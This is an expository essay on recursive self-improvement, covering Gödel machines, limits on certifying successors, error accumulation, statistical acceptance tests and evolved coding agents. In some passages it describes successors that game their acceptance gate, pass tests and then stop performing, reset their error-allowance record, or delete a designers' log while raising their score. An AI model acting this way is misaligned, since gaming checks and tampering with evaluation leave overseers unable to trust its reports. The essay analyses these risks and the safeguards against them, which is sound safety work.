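Schmidhuber's reply to Rice is that a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events. Theorem 1 needs only one input, but it also needs unlimited running time, which a finite life rules out too. So Schmidhuber is right in principle. A machine's score up to a fixed date is a limited score, and under the assumptions above a gate could calculate it exactly.

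But that calculation may take much longer than the machine's life, and a version of the old argument still applies to a faster gate. Suppose the chess program has 10¹⁵ cycles left and wins 60% of its games, and the gate takes 10⁹ cycles to reach a decision. A successor could spend its first 10⁹ cycles or so, about a millionth of its life, running the gate on itself. It then resigns every game if the gate accepts it, and wins 90% of its games if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, even though the machine's life is finite.

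This successor defeats any gate that takes less than a third of the remaining life, even if it wins nothing while it runs the gate. After a rejection, it has more than two thirds of that life left, and winning 90% of the games in that time is better than winning 60% over the whole period. Melo and colleagues make the related point that checking a finite computer generally requires a much larger one. A finite life therefore makes a perfect gate possible in principle, but too slow for the machine to use on itself.

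Schmidhuber's machine avoids accepting such a successor by requiring a proof. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent a proof that one particular program is better than another. Schmidhuber therefore concedes too much when he writes that, if we take Rice's notion of triviality to the extreme, only trivial improvements may be provably useful.

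### Can an agent certify its own generality?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to a different property of a successor: whether it has general intelligence. Majumdar defines this relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. The main theorem on certification is that no program can always halt and correctly determine from an agent's code whether the agent meets the definition. An agent therefore can't run such a test on itself or its successors. Majumdar concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are ill-posed if they rely on an agent certifying its own generality.

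The assumptions behind this theorem are harder to reconcile than those of Moser and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 lets programs run forever and whose Theorem 3 shows that time limits change the result. Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget, yet the proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs without one. If the budget limits computing time and every task has a fixed length, a computer can run an agent on any given task and measure its performance.

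There may still be infinitely many tasks, but finitely many of them account for almost all of the probability. If performance lies between 0 and 1, a program that can calculate these probabilities and the performance on each task can estimate the agent's average performance as accurately as we like. If an agent needs an average of at least 0.9 to qualify, an estimate of 0.93 that is accurate to within 0.01 shows that it qualifies. Only averages extremely close to 0.9 remain hard to judge. Majumdar's framework also allows tasks that never end, and this method may fail for those.

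Even where the theorem holds, it rules out only a test that gives the right answer for every agent. A self-improving agent could still certify some successors, for example by proving that they meet the definition, and reject the rest.

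## How errors accumulate when successors are accepted on evidence

An agent that can't prove its successors good has to accept some of them on evidence, and it will sometimes be wrong. How much this matters depends on whether a small error stays small once the successor starts choosing successors of its own. Tětek and colleagues studied this in 2020 by taking the perfectly rational agent of Everitt and colleagues' safety theorem and making it imperfect in one of four ways:

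- **Suboptimal choice:** the agent's choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one.
- **Misaligned utility:** its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- **Wrong beliefs:** its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε.
- **Wrong discounting:** it gives later steps less weight than it should.

The harm at step t is measured by the value lost from that step onwards. Value at step t counts in full, as it would for someone alive at the time, and is not discounted back to the start.

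### How a tolerance of 0.1 becomes a loss of 10

Only suboptimal choice can make the loss grow. If the agent will lose δ from step t onwards, this is worth only γ^(t−1) × δ to it at the first step, where γ is the discount factor. An agent with a tolerance of ε may therefore accept any δ up to ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. Since nobody can lose more than the maximum total, Tětek and colleagues' Theorem 7 limits the expected loss at step t to

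min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose a chess program can win every game, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It considers a line of successors that wins the first 44 games and resigns every game after that. On the first day, the resignations reduce the plan's discounted value by 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. This is less than ε, so the program may accept the plan.

| Game | Value lost from this game on | Theorem's limit |
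|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.56 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A program that kept its code and applied the same tolerance afresh each day would never resign, because losing a single game lowers the score by 1, which is more than the tolerance allows. The self-modifying program loses this protection, and by game 45 the program in charge no longer tries to win.

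The decline is faster when the agent is less patient, meaning that its discount factor γ is lower. With the same tolerance, the limit reaches the maximum loss at step 6 if γ is 0.5, but only after almost 700 steps if γ is 0.99. But judged from the first day, the agent never loses more than 0.1. The growth of the limit matters only to people who care about the later games for their own sake, such as designers who added the discount factor only to make planning easier.

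The limit also applies only on average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first opponent plays a rare opening, and the successor resigns every later game if that happens. On the first day, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09, which is within the tolerance. If the rare opening does occur, the program loses every game from the second on.

### Why the other three errors stay bounded

An agent with the wrong goal, beliefs or discount factor may still choose perfectly by its own standard. If it does, it installs only successors that are as good as itself by that standard, so they repeat its error but don't add to it. Tětek and colleagues show that such an agent has the same worst-case loss whether or not it can rewrite itself.

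For misaligned utility, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate the option it takes and underrate the one it should have taken. For wrong beliefs, the limit is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is about 1.65 with the same numbers.

Using the wrong discount factor can lose far more value, although the loss doesn't grow. Suppose a program with γ = 0.9 can either win its first seven games and lose all the rest, or lose the first seven and win all the rest. At that discount factor, the early wins are worth 5.2 and the later ones 4.8, so the program takes the early wins. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the early wins are worth 6.8 and the later ones 93.2, so the program has given up 86 out of a possible 100.

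These limits assume that the agent chooses perfectly. If it also chooses slightly suboptimally, exponential growth becomes possible again. This is a problem for agents that judge successors by testing them. In this model, an agent's beliefs cover only how the environment responds, so misjudging what a successor will do counts as a suboptimal choice.

The results describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will decline this way, and they leave out human operators who could notice the decline and correct it. But the results show that keeping each decision's error small does not guarantee good behaviour over a long series of rewrites.

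### One error allowance for all future tests

Statistical tests have a similar problem. Suppose the chess program uses a test that has a 5% chance of accepting a successor that is no better. If it tests 20 such successors independently, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

Statistical Gödel Machines, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, limit the chance of ever making this mistake. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and separate proposing a successor from confirming it. The proposer can use any method and look at development data any number of times. Once it has chosen a candidate, the system freezes the candidate, the current version and the rules of the test. It then compares the two versions on fresh data and switches only if the candidate passes.

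Fresh data matters because a proposer that tries many candidates will probably find one that did well by luck. That luck does not carry over to data that played no part in choosing the candidate.

Before each test, the system sets aside part of a fixed error allowance. A simple way to divide 5% is to halve the share each time:

2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% + … = 5%.

The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests. If those chances add up to no more than 5%, the overall chance stays within 5% however many tests the program runs. This holds even if the tests are not independent and earlier results influence which candidates come next. A failed test must also use up its share of the 5%, because otherwise the program could retest a useless candidate until it passed.

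Halving makes later tests very strict. Wu and colleagues mostly use shares of 5%/[k(k + 1)] for test k, which also add up to 5% but shrink more slowly. Suppose a new chess program scores 0.1 more per game than the old one against the same opponents, and we want a 90% chance of accepting it. With one of the simple tests that Wu and colleagues describe, the following numbers of paired games are enough:

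| Test | Share if halved | Paired games | Share of 5%/[k(k + 1)] | Paired games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,364 | 2.5% | 2,364 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4,358 | 0.045% | 3,684 |
| 40 | 0.000000000005% | 9,969 | 0.003% | 4,497 |

An improvement half as large needs four times as many games.

This test fixes the number of games in advance. Wu and colleagues also use a test that can stop early, which works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction, say 20%, on the new program doing better in each comparison. Its money grows by 20% when the new program does better and shrinks by 20% when it does worse. If the new program is no better on average, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The system can therefore check the total at any time and accept the new program once it reaches $40. That would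 take 21 better results in a row, or more comparisons if the results are mixed.

### What the allowance costs in practice

In the simplest experiment, a program estimates 36 integrals by dividing each interval into between 8 and 64 parts. A rewrite changes the number of parts, and the score is the share of integrals that the program solves to within 0.001. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals under each rule:

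| Rule for accepting a rewrite | Series with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check on 8 samples | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Fresh test, 5% error each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Fresh test, 5% error in total | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Fresh tests prevented the errors, but spreading the allowance did not help further. When the integrals had to be accurate to within 0.0001, the quick check also made no errors, and it reached the same final score as the fresh tests with fewer than half as many comparisons.

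The shared allowance did reduce errors in a second experiment with artificial data. With it, 0.15–0.20% of series contained a wrong acceptance, compared with 3.35–3.95% for separate 5% tests. But almost all of the additional errors under separate tests came from accepting rewrites that made no difference. A harmful rewrite was accepted in at most one series in 2,000.

The stricter rule also missed real improvements. It accepted 5.0 good rewrites per series instead of 5.4 when the larger gains were 0.25, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when they were 0.10. Part of the loss at 0.10 came from the test's 20% stake, which is too large for such small gains. However, Wu and colleagues calculate that by the tenth test, no test limited to 512 observations could detect a gain of 0.10 more than 14.6% of the time.

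Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The system accepted the first proposal, which trained the classifier further at a lower learning rate, after it passed a test on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The system rejected the second proposal, which gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 points in the fresh test. These two tests show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to estimate error rates over a long series. Wu and colleagues now call their earlier, longer training runs exploratory, because the records do not show that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

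In these experiments, the shared allowance never led to a better final score than separate 5% tests. It would be more valuable where one bad successor could do lasting damage, or where the series has many more than 40 tests.

### What a passed test leaves out

The guarantee covers only the average of one score on one source of test cases. A successor that scores higher on average may still fail disastrously in rare cases. The line of successors that resigns from game 45 onward can pass a 30-game test. The Gödel machine's target theorem, by contrast, covers all future reward.

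The guarantee also requires that no candidate can change certain parts of the system, including the evaluator, the access to test data, the test itself and the record of how much of the allowance remains. A successor that could reset this record could restore the full 5% allowance at any time.

The guarantee also does not ensure progress, since a system that rejects every successor meets it. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly one test's data can favour a real improvement over a useless change, the expected number of acceptances is finite. The system will then eventually stop accepting successors, even if good ones keep arriving. With 512 yes-or-no observations per test, their upper limit on the expected number is 0.05 × 2⁵¹², which is too large to help predict when a real system would stop. A system can avoid the result by collecting more data for later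 tests.

A weaker acceptance rule can let small losses add up. In 2021 Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied updates to medical prediction models under rules that accept a new version if it is not much worse than the old one. If the rule allows each update to lose one percentage point of accuracy, ten updates can lose ten points even though each passes its test. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep". Wu and colleagues require a strict improvement over the current version, which prevents this decline as long as the scoring measure stays the same and no test gives a wrong result.

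### Breeding coding agents

The best-known systems that choose successors by evidence don't use a shared allowance. They evolve coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its instructions and tools. Rewriting the scaffold is a coding task, so a better coding agent may also be better at improving itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one agent that could run commands and edit files. Their system repeated the following steps 80 times:

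1. It chose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent studied records of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks, and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

An agent could enter the archive even if it scored lower than its parent. Its chance of being chosen as a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of children it already had, but never reached zero. Suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children then gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen.

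On a subset of SWE-bench, a set of problems in real Python projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned, for example, to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to attempt a task several times and let a language model pick the best attempt.

Both the self-improvement and the archive helped. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad rewrite made later improvements harder. With the archive, the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, at steps 4 and 56.

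The archive also makes errors easier to reverse. The chess program hands over control when it accepts a successor, so a bad choice can be permanent. A bad agent in the archive wastes some computing time, but the system can still return to that agent's ancestors. This protection depends on an outside program that keeps the old versions and chooses among them.

Selection by score can still favour lucky agents. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 40%, the best would score about 55% on 60 tasks by chance. To reduce such errors, Zhang and colleagues tested the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. Luck cannot explain most of the rise in score from 20% to 50%. The best agent also did well in settings not used to select it. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent.

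### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that good coders make good modifications. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Using finished runs, they measured the correlation between the score that guided each search and the best score among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system that also relies on benchmark scores. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27. An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

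Wang and colleagues judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their estimate pools every test that members of the clade have taken:

estimate = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants passed 8 of 40, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 26 of 40. A itself scored higher, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) passed only 28% of tasks, compared with 60% for B's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. It picks parents by Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible success rate at random for each clade and taking the highest. Clades with few tests have more uncertain rates, so they are still sometimes chosen.

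This estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the estimate.

The improvement in predictions led to a smaller improvement in the final agents. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced one that solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Part of that reduction came from better scheduling, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop testing an unpromising agent after any task. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, its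 agents' success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also connect their measure to the original Gödel machine, in which a rewrite's value depends partly on the later rewrites it makes possible. They prove that knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to make the Gödel machine's choices. But the proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each rewrite uses one unit of the budget and that proofs use none. These assumptions remove much of the original problem, in which the machine has one life and loses reward while it searches. Their estimate of a clade's value also averages over the descendants found so far, whereas the true value depends on the best agent the clade will eventually contain.

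### Results from later in 2026

More recent systems have improved how agents write their modifications. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent edits its code after studying one failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let it compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another line. Both systems used the same small language model and the same number of tests:

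| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| 60 from Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The last row shows why the choice of test matters. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but scored slightly lower than its ancestor on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues tested only part of that benchmark, so the small drop may be noise, but the large gain clearly did not carry over. They also warn that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

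*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tests a method that predicts how useful a code change will be before running it, based on the text of the change and its parent's score. It compares this method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, using equal numbers of tests and twelve runs per setting, and reports scores on tasks that were not used to choose the agents. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the starting agent solved 81.2%, the Huxley method's choice 85.1% and the new method's choice 87.0%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two were almost equal, at 86.5% and 86.6%. Both methods therefore improved on the starting agent on unseen tasks, but it is less clear which one chooses better.

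### What these machines cannot rewrite

The systems share a name with the Gödel machine, but none of them requires a proof, and they differ in how much of themselves they can change:

| System | Grounds for accepting a rewrite | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | proof of higher expected utility | any part of the software | the hardware |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | test on fresh data | the model, its training or its task code | the evaluator, the test and the allowance |
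| Darwin Gödel Machine | runs and can still edit code | the agent's scaffold | the language model, the benchmark, the archive's rules and parent selection |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | the same, with clade scores guiding the search | the agent's scaffold | the language model, the benchmark and the search rules |

In the breeding systems, a parent agent writes a child, but a fixed outside program selects which agents reproduce and which one to return at the end, so the agents don't choose their successors.

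Some later systems make more of this machinery changeable. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also modify how it proposes and applies changes. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the coding agent together with a reviewer that gives a judgement before the full benchmark. The system in the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) scores agents by their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but the scores come from a frozen evaluator.

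A fixed evaluator prevents a successor from making its own test easier, but anything the evaluator omits goes unchecked in every generation. For example, if a rewrite solves one more coding task but deletes a log kept for the designers, the benchmark score goes up and the agent's descendants lack the log too. Zhang and colleagues warn that this selection could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmark omits properties such as safety. They ran their agents in isolated environments, kept a record of every code change and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They suggest adding safety to the evaluation criteria, or making part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.
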